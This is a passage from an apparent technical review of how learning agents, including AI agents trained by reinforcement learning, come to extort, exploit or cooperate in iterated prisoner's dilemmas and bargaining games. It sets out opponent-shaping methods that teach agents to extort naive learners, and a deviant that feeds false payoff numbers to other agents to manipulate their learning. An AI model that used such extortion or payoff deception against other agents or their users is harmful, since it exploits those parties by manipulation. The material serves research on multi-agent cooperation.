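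M-FOS also trained extensively, on batches of 4,096 games against learners of the same type, each with a new random starting strategy. An agent meeting an unfamiliar kind of learner wouldn't have had this practice, so a developer who can simulate the intended opponent is in a much better position to produce an extortioner.

The learner must also adapt faster than the agent exploiting it. M-FOS's outer network stays fixed while B makes 100 updates. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) uses the same arrangement for language models, and slowly evolving hosts had the same advantage over their symbionts in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. If A and B updated equally often, it would be harder for A to distinguish B's responses to its behaviour from B's other changes.

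But researchers don't have to build this difference in speed into the training. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent against random memory-one strategies until it could work out a good reply to each within a single game of 100 rounds. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. The frozen agent still learned quickly within each game by adapting to the history of play, which was enough to make it exploitable.

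Finally, the opponent must not shape back effectively. LOLA agents cooperated with each other, as did M-FOS agents, and neither side took a larger share. But being able to shape doesn't fully protect an agent, since the genetic-algorithm version of M-FOS left LOLA slightly worse off than mutual defection would have. LOLA's short horizon probably made it vulnerable, although the version of M-FOS trained with PPO had the same 100-step horizon as the genetic-algorithm version and cooperated with LOLA.

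## From 2022: competition between learning rules

Agents that exploit naive learners can earn high payoffs, but they will become common only if their learning rule does better than the alternatives. When developers and users keep the agents that do well and drop the rest, they select among learning rules by the payoffs each rule eventually brings. McAvoy and colleagues modelled this kind of selection in their 2022 study of selfish learning.

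### A selfish rule and a fair-minded one

The study compares two trial-and-error learning rules. Each player has a memory-one strategy. At each learning step, one player considers a nearby strategy, whose probabilities differ from the current ones by at most 0.1. A selfish learner (called naive in earlier sections) switches if its own payoff would rise against the opponent's current strategy.

The other rule is fairness-mediated team learning. A player using it has two aims, raising the players' total payoff and reducing the difference between their payoffs, and pursues one of them at each step. It chooses the total with probability

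ω = e^(−d²/(2σ²)),

where d is the current difference in payoffs and σ is the player's tolerance of inequality. With σ = 0.1, the value used for donation games, ω is 1 when payoffs are equal, 0.61 when they differ by 0.1 and 0.01 when they differ by 0.3.

McAvoy and colleagues gave 100,000 pairs of learners random initial strategies in a donation game with benefit 2 and cost 1. They let each pair learn until neither player had changed its strategy for 10,000 steps. About 94% of pairs of selfish learners ended in defection and 6% in cooperation. When one player was fair-minded and the other selfish, more than 99% of pairs ended close to full cooperation, with equal payoffs.

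In the running game, a fair-minded learner, A, can lead a selfish learner, B, out of mutual defection. Both start with a payoff of 0, so A looks for a higher total. Suppose A begins to cooperate with probability 0.1 after mutual defection. A's long-run payoff falls to −0.09 and B's rises to 0.27, which raises the total but opens a gap of 0.36. A will almost certainly pursue fairness next, by cooperating less with an opponent that only defects. As A alternates between these two aims, its responses to B's cooperation also change, and eventually they reward B enough that B gains by cooperating. A selfish learner would never take the first step, because doing so initially lowers its own payoff.

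Both aims are necessary. In further simulations, a learner that aimed only for a high total payoff came to cooperate unconditionally with a selfish partner that defected. One that aimed only for equality got equal but low payoffs, and one that combined equality with self-interest did about as badly as a selfish learner.

### Which rule spreads

McAvoy and colleagues studied selection between the two rules by calculating the average payoff each rule earns against itself and against the other after a given number of learning steps. They put these payoffs into the replicator equation, in which the rule with the higher average payoff spreads. The result depends on how long players can learn before selection acts.

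With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning wins, because fair-minded learners have given up some payoff to encourage cooperation but have not yet benefited. With somewhat more steps, whichever rule is common enough at the start takes over. With more than about 60, fair-minded learning spreads even if only one player in a thousand uses it at first. A developer who compared learning rules after a brief trial could therefore choose the one that does worse in the long run.

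A selfish learner never earns less than its fair-minded partner in any of the games studied, yet selfish learning can still die out because selfish learners do badly with each other. The same is true of extortion in large populations. In the long run of this donation game, two selfish learners average about 0.06 each, while every pair that includes a fair-minded learner averages nearly 1 each. Selfish learners therefore do almost as well as anyone else once nearly all their partners are fair-minded, so selection against the last few selfish learners is weak.

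The table shows how often learning led to roughly the highest possible total payoff in different games, and which rule spreads when players have a long time to learn. In a stag hunt, cooperating is a player's best reply to cooperation, but cooperating alone is the worst outcome. In a snowdrift game, a player would rather cooperate alone than have both defect. In the hero game, players do best by choosing different actions but disagree about who should take which action.

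| Game | Two selfish learners | One of each | Rule that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 6% | over 99% | Fair-minded |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns beats mutual cooperation | 5% | over 99% | Fair-minded |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is worse than mutual defection | 3% | 20% | Fair-minded |
| Stag hunt, two versions | 63%, 38% | 90%, 60% | Fair-minded |
| Snowdrift where mutual cooperation is best | 25% | 98% | Fair-minded |
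| Snowdrift where taking turns is best | over 99% | over 99% | Nearly neutral |
| Hero game | over 99% | over 99% | Nearly neutral |

In the last two games, selfish pairs reach a high total payoff but usually divide it unequally. Fair-minded learners divide it equally, but this gives them no selective advantage because selection depends only on average payoffs. So selection favours fairness here only when fairness helps players reach a better joint outcome.

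In the third row's game, one player's cooperation lowers the total payoff if the other keeps defecting, so even two fair-minded learners can get stuck in mutual defection. McAvoy and colleagues prove that a pair can't settle into mutual defection in any donation game if at least one player is fair-minded, because a little cooperation always raises the total.

They also prove, more generally, that an invader has no advantage if the residents, who all use one rule, earn the highest possible payoff with each other and never earn less than the invader when they meet it. In the running game, two players can't average more than 2 each, so an invader that earns no more than the resident it meets earns at most 2, which residents already get from each other.

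### The extortionate learner that did not compete

That proof does not cover a learner that earns more than its partner, as an extortioner tries to do. The evolutionary contests included no extortionate rule, but McAvoy and colleagues tested one against a selfish learner. A player using the extortionate rule tries to raise the total payoff as long as it earns at least twice as much as its opponent, and otherwise tries to restore that ratio. It searches by trial and error, unlike the enforcers of 2025.

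In the donation game with benefit 2 and cost 1, the extortionate learner averaged a payoff of 1.18 and the selfish learner 0.59. A fixed extortioner with factor 2 would get 1.2 against an unconditional cooperator, who would get 0.6, so the extortionate learner achieved about 98% of the fixed extortioner's payoff.

These figures allow a rough guess at what selection would do. Two extortionate learners can't each earn twice as much as the other unless both earn 0, so suppose they both earn 0. Each rule can then invade the other, because a rare extortionate learner earns 1.18 among selfish learners, who earn 0.06 with each other, and a rare selfish learner earns 0.59 among extortionate ones. The population would balance at about two-thirds extortionate learners, with an average payoff of 0.41. Extortion could therefore establish itself among selfish learners, which it couldn't do against win-stay,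 lose-shift in the studies of fixed strategies.

Fair-minded learners would earn nearly 1 from each selfish learner, so they could enter this mixture if they also earned more than about 0.1 from each extortionate one. Nobody has reported what they would earn from extortionate learners.

A population of fair-minded learners would probably resist strong extortion. In the running game, a fixed extortioner with factor 3 earns a payoff of 2.4 times its opponent's cooperation rate, so it beats the residents' payoff of 2 only if the opponent cooperates in more than 83% of rounds. The extortioner would then earn over 1.3 more than its opponent. A fair-minded learner with σ = 0.1 would start to withdraw cooperation long before the gap grew that large.

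Mild extortion is harder to rule out. With a factor of 1.05, full cooperation gives the extortioner a payoff of 2.02 and its opponent 1.93. The gap is small enough that the opponent prioritises the total payoff in 63% of its learning steps. Even so, the extortioner would do better than the residents only if its opponent cooperated in about 99% of rounds.

### What people's choices suggest

McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the 2014 student experiment to see whether people learn selfishly. They focused on the factor-3 extortioner and its generous counterpart. Both programs reward cooperation equally, so a selfish learner should learn to cooperate with both. A learner who wants equal payoffs should cooperate fully only with the generous program.

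In the first three rounds, students cooperated 31.3% of the time with each program. In the last three, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program but only 33.3% with the extortioner. In simulations, selfish learners came to cooperate equally with both programs, while fair-minded learners cooperated fully only with the generous one.

The students' behaviour fits the fair-minded rule better, but only 16 students faced each of these two programs, and a habit of copying the program's last move could also explain it.

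### Fairness among learners who bargain

Fair-minded learning can also spread when the players care mostly about themselves. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* models a bargaining game in which two players each demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units of a stock of 10. They get what they demand if the demands total at most 10, and nothing otherwise. Selfish players value only their own share, while inequity-averse players value their own share minus a quarter of the difference between the two shares.

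Each pair plays 50 rounds. Both players start with random beliefs and don't know each other's type. They learn by fictitious play, forming beliefs from each other's past demands and choosing the demand with the highest expected value. Selection then acts on the units they obtain, regardless of how much they value them.

| Player | Average units against a selfish player | Average units against an inequity-averse player |
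|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Inequity-averse | 236 | 234 |

Inequity-averse players get higher payoffs against both types, so their share always grows. Torsell also simulated populations of 200, and inequity-averse players took over in 990 of 1,000 runs. The other ten runs all began with very few of them.

Inequity-averse players benefit in two ways. Two of them agree after about 3 rounds, compared with 6 for two selfish players, so they waste less of the stock. When a mixed pair settles on an unequal split, the inequity-averse player gets the larger share more often than the selfish player does (7.2% of all runs, compared with 2.1%). It is much less willing to make a low demand, so the selfish player usually gives way first.

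The same reluctance would make greed less profitable. Suppose a player always demands 7.5 and its opponent starts with a belief weight of 0.5 on each demand, which is the average starting weight in the simulations. Under Torsell's learning rule, a selfish opponent gives in after about 25 rounds. An inequity-averse opponent would take about 75, but the game lasts only 50, so the greedy player would earn nothing. Against the selfish opponent it would earn less than 190 units, which is also well below the averages in the table.

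Torsell did not include such a player, and warns that other types or games could change the outcome. Kim and Lee's *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* (2023) gives an example. Fair players did better than selfish ones in their model too, because they bid less and reached agreement more often. But this result no longer held when players were even slightly uncertain about their opponent's type. Torsell's players are always uncertain about type, so something else must explain the difference between the models, perhaps the time his players have to learn from experience.

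### Selfish learners with unequal learning rates

Learners can reach cooperation without caring about fairness. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 selfish learners in a donation game where the benefit was twice the cost. Each learner's strategy consists of its probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates (reciprocity) and its probability of cooperating after the other player defects (forgiveness). All learners play each other, then simultaneously adjust both probabilities in the direction that raises their own average payoff fastest.

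The population ended up always defecting when everyone had the same learning rate, but approached generous tit-for-tat when learning rates varied widely, between 0.01 and 0.39. In this report's example game, generous tit-for-tat is the equalizer that Press proposed as an enforceable treaty. It fixes the other player's payoff at 2.

Both populations first lose almost all their forgiveness. In the running game, a player that never forgives and returns cooperation with a probability between 1/3 and 1 is an extortioner. Selfish learners therefore go through a stage in which many of them extort before they reach cooperation.

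What happens next depends on how much reciprocity remains. Wolfe and Plotkin prove sufficient conditions for each outcome, which give two thresholds for a mixture of factor-3 extortioners and constant defectors in the running game. If extortioners make up less than about 11%, everyone ends up defecting. If they make up more than about 44%, everyone's reciprocity rises until the population reaches tit-for-tat, provided that forgiveness stays at its minimum. Between these thresholds, the conditions don't determine the outcome.

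In the full simulations, forgiveness rises from its minimum. Once the others reciprocate enough, a learner gains by cooperating more, even after defections, and the population moves on to generous tit-for-tat. Extortioners help the population out of defection, as they did in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, but here the extortioners learn to be generous.

Unequal learning rates matter because slow learners preserve reciprocity. At first, every learner gains by reducing both reciprocity and forgiveness, and fast learners soon lose most of both. Slow learners have barely changed by the time defection is common. In a population of defectors, reducing forgiveness still raises a learner's payoff, but reciprocity hardly affects it because there is almost no cooperation to return. The slow learners then lose their forgiveness but keep their reciprocity.

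Wolfe and Plotkin tested this by changing the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. A population that had started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after they gave everyone the same low rate, and one that had started with equal rates still ended in defection after they varied them. So the variation has its effect early, by preserving strategies the population already has.

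Cooperation also became more frequent as the benefit rose relative to the cost, and at some low benefits no amount of variation in learning rates was enough. Small random changes to strategies also led a population with equal learning rates to something like generous tit-for-tat, but an isolated pair with such changes still ended up defecting. A developer who trains only two selfish agents together may therefore see defection where a large, varied population would have learned to cooperate.

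Generous tit-for-tat is a weak defence against exploitation. Because it fixes the other player's payoff, nobody loses by changing strategy a little, so a small disturbance can push the population away from it. Populations with varied learning rates always recovered in 500 simulated disturbances, while those with equal rates never did.

An extortioner that didn't learn would also be at no disadvantage while rare. In the running game, an extortioner with factor 3 would earn 2 from each generous player, the same as those players earn from each other, and the generous player would earn 0.67. Selection would disfavour extortioners only as they began to meet each other. Wolfe and Plotkin leave the full set of memory-one strategies, which includes many more extortionate strategies, to future work.

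### Exploiting a rule that maximises the total

Other learning rules aim directly for the best joint outcome, which appeals to engineers but may leave the rules' users open to exploitation. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) study rules that are completely uncoupled, meaning each player knows only its own past actions and payoffs. One use is in wind farms, where each turbine slows the wind for others but the operator wants the most total power.

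Their main example gives each player a mood. A content player nearly always repeats its action and rarely experiments with another, but it usually becomes discontent if its payoff changes. A discontent player acts at random and is more likely to become content again when its payoff is high. As experiments become very rare, the players spend nearly all their time at the outcome with the highest total payoff. This works if everyone follows the rule and the game is interdependent, meaning that any group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it.

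A single deviant can change the outcome of this process. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.5 each for mutual cooperation, 0.2 each for mutual defection, 0.8 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, two players using the rule settle on mutual cooperation. Shah and Marden design a different rule for the deviant, which makes it readily become discontent at any payoff below its maximum. The deviant's random moves then keep unsettling the other player until the two reach the deviant's best outcome, in which it gets 0.8 and the other player gets 0.

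To achieve this, the deviant has to react to its payoffs, as an extortioner does, because the other player would learn to defect against a player that always defected. The result is harsher than extortion, since the other player ends up below the mutual-defection payoff of 0.2.

Shah and Marden then prove that no completely uncoupled learning rule has both of the following properties:

- If every player follows the rule, it leads them only to outcomes with the highest total payoff, in every finite interdependent game.
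- In every finite interdependent game, no player can strictly increase its own long-run payoff by switching alone to another completely uncoupled rule.

In the proof, the deviant follows the same rule as everyone else but replaces each payoff it receives with a different number, keeping the order from worst to best. The others can't see the deviant's payoffs, so learning proceeds as it would in a game where the false numbers were real. By the first property, the players then maximise a total that includes the false numbers instead of the deviant's real payoffs.

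The same deception works in the game used as the running example. The table shows that game's payoffs after adding 1 and dividing by 5, so that they lie between 0 and 1.

| Outcome | Deviant's payoff | Number the deviant uses | Other player's payoff | Total with the false number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| Only the deviant defects | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
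| Only the other defects | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

The total payoff calculated with the false number is highest when only the deviant defects, so the players settle on that outcome. Under the original payoffs, the deviant then earns 3 and the other player earns −1.

The theorem shows that some player can gain in some game, but not that such deviants would spread, though in the running game they probably would. If both players use the false numbers, the two outcomes in which only one player defects tie for the highest total, 0.9. If each is the defector half the time, both average 1.

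| | Against an honest player | Against a deviant |
|---|---|---|
| Honest player earns | 2 | −1 |
| Deviant earns | 3 | 1 |

The choice of learning rule has become a prisoner's dilemma. Deviants earn more than honest players whichever rule their partner uses, so selection would replace the honest rule. The average payoff would then fall from 2 to 1. Unlike extortioners, these deviants earn something from each other, so they keep their advantage as they spread.

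The theorem doesn't apply to fairness-mediated team learning because its users also consider their opponent's payoff, and because it doesn't reach the best outcome in every game. If a fair-minded learner saw itself earning −1 while its opponent earned 3, it would try to narrow the gap, usually by cooperating less. This safeguard depends on knowing the opponent's true payoff. An AI agent often won't know the payoff of an agent from another developer, and an opponent that could understate its payoff might be able to exploit a fair-minded learner.

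## From 2024: what happens when extorting learners train against each other

Fair-minded learners share payoffs because their learning rule makes them, but agents that pursue only their own payoff can also end up sharing equally, even after they have learned to extort. M-FOS agents exploit naive learners, but they came to cooperate when Lu and colleagues trained them against each other. Two fixed extortioners earn nothing from each other, which is largely why extortion fails in big populations. But learning agents can change their strategies, and when both are extorting, each gains by becoming more cooperative.

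### Why mutual extortion doesn't last

Suppose A and B both extort with factor 3 in the running game. Each cooperates with probability 0.6 after the other cooperates and never after the other defects, so both earn 0. A then begins to forgive, sometimes cooperating after B defects.

Each act of forgiveness lowers A's payoff by 1. B returns it with probability 0.6, which adds 1.8 to A's payoff on average, for a net gain of 0.8. A also returns B's cooperation with probability 0.6, so the exchange repeats with probability 0.36. One act of forgiveness therefore leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56, exchanges, and A gains 0.8 × 1.56 = 1.25. B gains 2.4 from each exchange, or 3.75 in total.

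*Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) gives a formula for how often two such players cooperate in the long run. If A forgives with probability q, A cooperates in a fraction q/(0.64 + 0.6q) of rounds, and B cooperates 0.6 times as often. For small q, A's payoff rises by 1.25 per unit of q and B's by 3.75. B gains three times as much because its payoff link still holds, but A also gains, which is enough reason for a learner that pursues only its own payoff to change.

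B has the same reason to forgive. If both forgive equally, each gains 5 per unit of forgiveness, with 1.25 coming from its own forgiveness and 3.75 from the other's. The table shows two players who learn at the same rate, each changing its probabilities in proportion to the effect on its own payoff. Reciprocity is again the probability of cooperating after the other has cooperated.

| Share of rounds in which each cooperates | Reciprocity | Forgiveness | Payoff to each |
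|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.40 | 2 |

At first almost only forgiveness changes, because there is hardly any cooperation to return. As cooperation spreads, reciprocity starts to matter more and rises faster. Both players end up with the generous strategy whose payoff link has the same slope as that of the extortionate strategy they started with.

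This works only if neither player's demands are too extreme. A player gains by cooperating more only while the other's responsiveness (reciprocity minus forgiveness) is above 1/3. In the table, responsiveness falls from 0.60 to 0.43 before recovering. If both players start with an extortion factor above about 4.2, responsiveness falls to 1/3 and progress stops. With a factor of 10, they would stall with each cooperating in 14% of rounds and earning 0.28. Any small difference between them would upset this balance. In Fujimoto and Kaneko's similar model, only full cooperation and full defection are stable in games like this one.

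The players must also learn at roughly the same speed. Suppose B keeps its extortion strategy while A learns. By the time A cooperates in about 39% of rounds, its forgiveness has risen enough to bring its responsiveness below 1/3. If B then started to learn, it would gain by cooperating less. If B never learned, A would end up cooperating in every round.

Neither player in this calculation foresees how the other will learn. Each concedes to the other's current strategy, just as a naive learner concedes to a fixed extortioner, and because both concede, they end up equal.

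### How COALA-PG assigns credit

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* trains agents to extort using a method called COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients). In the main prisoner's dilemma experiments, a naive learner plays 16 ten-round games in parallel against a COALA-PG agent, then updates its policy on all 16. This happens 20 times before the COALA-PG agent updates its own weights. The agent's network keeps a memory of earlier games in the same sequence, so it can detect changes in the learner's behaviour.

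The difficulty is deciding how much credit each action deserves for later rewards. An action affects the rest of its own game directly. It affects the other 15 sequences only later, through the learner's next update. COALA-PG therefore gives each action this credit:

(1/16) × (reward in the rest of the current game) + (1/16) × (reward in all later games, summed over all 16 sequences).

Training then adds up the adjustments for all the actions. M-FOS's update omits the first 1/16, so immediate rewards count 16 times too heavily relative to the effects of shaping. A simpler method counts only the later rewards in an action's own sequence. It misses most of the shaping effect because it leaves out the other 15 sequences, and it did no better than M-FOS against naive learners.

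When two COALA-PG agents play each other, neither updates its weights between games, so neither can shape the other's learning. Training then uses the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the other agent as fixed. Each agent therefore learns about the other as a naive learner would, as in the table above.

To check whether the agents had learned extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, the researchers used a version with memory-one strategies and exactly calculated payoffs. The game was a donation game with benefit 2 and cost 1, as in this section's other experiments with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. After training 64 agents against naive learners, they searched for the extortionate strategy closest to each agent's four probabilities. The fit was close for the trained agents and poor for 64 random strategies. They didn't expect an exact match, because an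 agent earns rewards throughout its opponent's learning, while Press and Dyson's formulas cover only long-run payoffs between fixed strategies.

### Why the group needs naive learners

The researchers then took agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other. Their extortionate strategies became cooperative. This explains why Lu and colleagues had to train M-FOS against naive learners first. Each agent learns to reciprocate in that stage, and once both reciprocate enough, each can raise its payoff by forgiving.

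Agents can also go through both kinds of training at once. In the version with exact payoffs, learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other if they also trained against naive learners, but ended up defecting if they didn't.

Naive learners give learning-aware agents a way out of universal defection. When two agents always defect against each other, neither can raise its payoff by making a small change to its strategy. Against a naive learner, such an agent can do so by sometimes cooperating after a round in which only the learner cooperated, because this rewards the learner's cooperation and encourages more of it. As the learning-aware agents become more responsive for this reason, they also give each other a reason to forgive. Agents that began with a 1% chance of cooperating after any outcome learned full cooperation in this way, though they learned to shape the naive learners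 well before they cooperated with each other.

In the mixed group, agents that started with tit-for-tat also moved away from it. Their new strategy taught naive learners to cooperate faster, and they still cooperated fully with each other.

The experiments with neural networks had similar results. There were four learning-aware agents, and three-quarters of their opponents were naive learners. No agent was told what kind of opponent it faced. Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other, while agents trained with the two rival methods defected. When the researchers removed the naive learners, the COALA-PG agents defected too.

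A COALA-PG agent could get an M-FOS agent to cooperate. When the two trained with each other and with naive learners, they earned rewards of 0.850 and 0.853, close to the reward of 1 for full mutual cooperation. M-FOS agents that trained with each other and the same naive learners had ended up defecting.

Extortion persists in these groups. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* reports that its agents cooperate with each other and extort naive learners, although its most detailed measurements of extortion come from agents trained only against naive learners. An agent needs more than a one-round memory to do both. A memory-one player that always continues mutual cooperation can't keep taking more than an equal share from an unconditional cooperator, because once both have cooperated, they go on cooperating. A network that remembers earlier games can treat the two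 kinds of opponent differently, as the selective strategies in Knight and colleagues' tournaments do.

### LOLA agents that look too far ahead

LOLA agents cooperated with each other without any naive learners in the group. Each agent still accounted for naive learning, because LOLA evaluates a strategy as if the opponent had already taken a naive learning step. The COALA-PG paper tested what happens when LOLA looks further ahead, with 64 runs for each setting. Two LOLA agents learned to cooperate when they looked a few steps ahead, but their payoffs were low when they looked many steps ahead.

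A LOLA agent's imaginary learner starts from the other agent's real strategy. After one or two steps, the learner is still close to that strategy, so the LOLA agent is in effect both shaping a learner and responding to a real opponent that is trying to shape the LOLA agent. After 20 steps, the learner has moved so far from its starting point that the real opponent hardly matters.

In the running game, suppose A assumes B will keep learning until it always cooperates. If A's reciprocity is p, A expects to earn 3 − p, so it lowers p. It stops just above 1/3, because below that the imaginary B would learn to defect. Forgiveness appears useless to A, since it expects B never to defect. If B reasons the same way, both end up returning very little cooperation and never forgiving, and both earn 0.

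To confirm that this was mutual extortion, the researchers froze a strategy that LOLA had learned with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The strategy extorted the learner, whereas unconditional defection would have given the learner no reason to cooperate. The low payoffs between the two LOLA agents must therefore have come from each trying to extort the other.

The researchers addressed this by mixing in the ordinary gradient, which treats the other agent's current strategy as fixed. With 20 look-ahead steps, they gave this gradient 60% of the weight, and payoffs improved. A longer look-ahead therefore makes an agent better at extorting naive learners, but two such agents can do worse against each other unless they also respond to each other's current strategy.

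### Sharing the cleaning

Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma takes a single move, but in CleanUp-lite, a small two-player video game, it takes a series of coordinated actions. On a five-by-four grid, players earn 1 for each apple they pick in an orchard. Dirt collects in a nearby river, and the more dirt there is, the more slowly apples grow. With three dirty cells, no new apples appear. Players can clean the river, but they earn nothing for it and have less time for picking. They can also zap each other, which freezes the target for five steps.

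When trained only against naive learners, COALA-PG agents led the learners to zap less and to do more of the cleaning than the agents did. The learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. This resembles extortion in that both sides gain while one does more of the work, but the researchers didn't test whether the payoffs followed a fixed ratio.

In a second experiment, the agents trained against a mixture of naive learners and each other. COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly, zapped each other less and earned more than agents trained with the rival methods. The naive learners would have learned too slowly from scratch, so each began as a copy of one of the learning-aware agents. Cooperation in this game therefore depended on both including naive learners and giving them a head start.

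### Learners that adapt within a single game

Weis and colleagues trained agents without using naive learners that update their weights. The agents were recurrent networks that could use the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy with randomly chosen probabilities. It had to work out from the moves alone which kind of opponent it faced.

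They tried two training methods. The first, A2C, is a standard form of reinforcement learning that treats other agents as part of the environment. The second, which they call predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict how games will unfold. The agent then simulates the next 15 rounds and favours actions that lead to higher rewards. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other across 10 runs.

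Training against random opponents taught the agents to adjust to each new opponent within a game. It didn't teach cooperation directly, because most random opponents don't reciprocate enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and the agents learned to defect against those that didn't resemble tit-for-tat. Adjusting within a game makes the agents naive learners on a short timescale, while changes to their weights allow them to shape others on a long one.

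Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages, starting with the experiment in which a new agent learned to extort a frozen one. The new agent averaged about 0.9 a round when trained with predictive policy improvement and about 1.25 with A2C. Mutual cooperation earns each agent 1 a round, so the agent trained with predictive policy improvement earned more than its opponent but no more than it would have from mutual cooperation. The A2C agent's play was less regular, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a more complex way to exploit its particular opponent.

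Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two of these extortionate agents against each other. With predictive policy improvement, each agent's attempts at extortion made the other more cooperative within a game, and weight updates then reinforced the change until both cooperated. With A2C, pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

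In two further experiments, the agents ended up defecting:

- The researchers removed the random memory-one players, so that agents trained only against another learning agent. With predictive policy improvement, they also replaced the initial training data, which had come from games between such players, with random moves.
- They kept the random players but gave each agent information about its opponent at the start of the game. This was either the opponent's exact probabilities or a marker showing that it was another learning agent.

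The second result is surprising because recognising their own kind helped payoff-linking strategies in earlier population studies. Adami and Hintze's tagged equalizers, for instance, were designed to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues' agents had no such rule. Once they knew who they were playing, they didn't have to infer it from the opponent's moves and could learn a separate policy for fellow learners. That policy didn't have to adapt during the game, so the other agent couldn't shape it. The two agents then learned to defect against each other, as naive learners usually do. A label that identifies other AI agents may therefore reduce cooperation if the agents have not already learned how to treat each other.

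### Extortion or simply reciprocity?

Weis and colleagues argue that mutual extortion drives the agents towards cooperation. Their experiments show that two extorting agents can become cooperative and that the agents need to adapt within games, but not that extortion is necessary. Partway through training, agents in the mixed group tried to extort each other at the start of games and cooperated more later in the same games. But these agents were also learning to reciprocate, which is hard to separate from extortion because an extortioner has to reciprocate to some extent.

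The difference between them is clearer in the running game. When two players never forgive and both have reciprocity p, a player that begins to forgive gains (3p − 1)/(1 − p²) per unit of forgiveness.

| Extortion factor of both players | Reciprocity | Gain from beginning to forgive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 4.40 |

The less the players extort, the more each gains by forgiving. The reciprocity that extortion shares with tit-for-tat leads them to cooperate, and demanding a larger share weakens this effect. Extortion matters because training for reward against naive learners produces it, and it happens to include enough reciprocity. Any other training that made agents responsive enough should also lead to cooperation, possibly more effectively.

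The agents have each learned that cooperating is profitable against an opponent that reciprocates, so their cooperation isn't evidence that they have become unwilling to extort. If an agent's equally capable opponent were replaced by one that adapts without reciprocating, self-interest would favour exploiting the replacement.

### Repeating the results in other settings

Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the COALA-PG results in their 2026 study of update rules. No code was available, so they rebuilt the method from its description. Their version learned to extort naive learners faster than the original did, but it failed to produce cooperation in the mixed group. It scored 0.035 on their measure of how much of the original result they had recovered, below the minimum of 0.5 they had set. An error in the reconstruction could explain this, but cooperation in the mixed group is harder to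 reproduce than extortion of naive learners.

They also entered their version in a tournament with M-FOS and SHAPER. All three had trained only against naive learners. Their networks' weights stayed fixed during the tournament, but the agents could still adjust their play between matches. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a payoff of 3 per round, and mutual defection gave each 1. The table shows the average payoff to the agent named on the left.

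| | Against M-FOS | Against SHAPER | Against rebuilt COALA-PG | Against a naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | – | 1.42 | 1.25 | 3.88 |
| SHAPER | 1.35 | – | 1.34 | 3.53 |
| Rebuilt COALA-PG | 1.18 | 1.36 | – | 2.02 |
| Naive learner | 1.08 | 1.57 | 1.93 | – |

The three shaping agents scored little more against each other than they would have through mutual defection. They could adjust between matches but stayed in conflict, because their training had prepared them only for opponents that give way. Agents released after training only against naive learners could therefore do as badly together as fixed extortioners, even if further training would have led them to cooperate. The rebuilt COALA-PG agent also barely outscored the naive learner here. It had trained against a different kind of naive learner and in shorter matches, so its skill at extortion didn't transfer well.

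The update rule that Lee and colleagues discovered did much better. In the same game, it earned 3.96 while the naive learner earned 0.90, and it earned 2.93 against copies of itself. But when copies trained together, the researchers rewarded them for their average payoff, which directly encourages cooperation. The result shows that one agent can exploit naive learners and cooperate with copies of itself, but not that two self-interested extortioners would end up cooperating.

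### Equal learners with unequal payoffs

The choice of game matters too. Fujimoto and Kaneko found that two players with identical learning rules can settle into a stable relationship in which one earns more than the other, in games where defecting gains a player more against a cooperator than against a defector. Press and Dyson's payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 have this property, because defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. In any donation game, defecting gains a player the same amount in both cases.

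The players remember only their opponent's last move and gradually change their probabilities of cooperating to raise their own payoffs. One set of simulations raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 3.25. Both players started with a reciprocity of 0.9, and player 1 started with a forgiveness of 0.1. Changing only player 2's initial forgiveness led to very different results.

| Player 2's initial forgiveness | Where learning ends |
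|---|---|
| 0.10 | Both cooperate |
| 0.25 | Player 1 exploits player 2 |
| 0.65 | Both cooperate |
| 0.70 | Player 2 exploits player 1 |

With an initial forgiveness of 0.25, player 2 becomes so forgiving that player 1 starts to defect more, and player 2 keeps cooperating because it would lose by stopping. At 0.65, player 1 exploits player 2 too heavily for this to last. Player 2 then forgives less, and both return to cooperation. At 0.70, player 2 punishes so heavily that player 1 ends up making the concessions.

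In these unequal relationships, the exploited player still earns more than it would from mutual defection, and the exploiting player often earns more than it would from mutual cooperation. These payoffs resemble those between an extortioner and a learner that has given in. But here both players learn at the same speed, and neither can raise its payoff by changing its strategy slightly.

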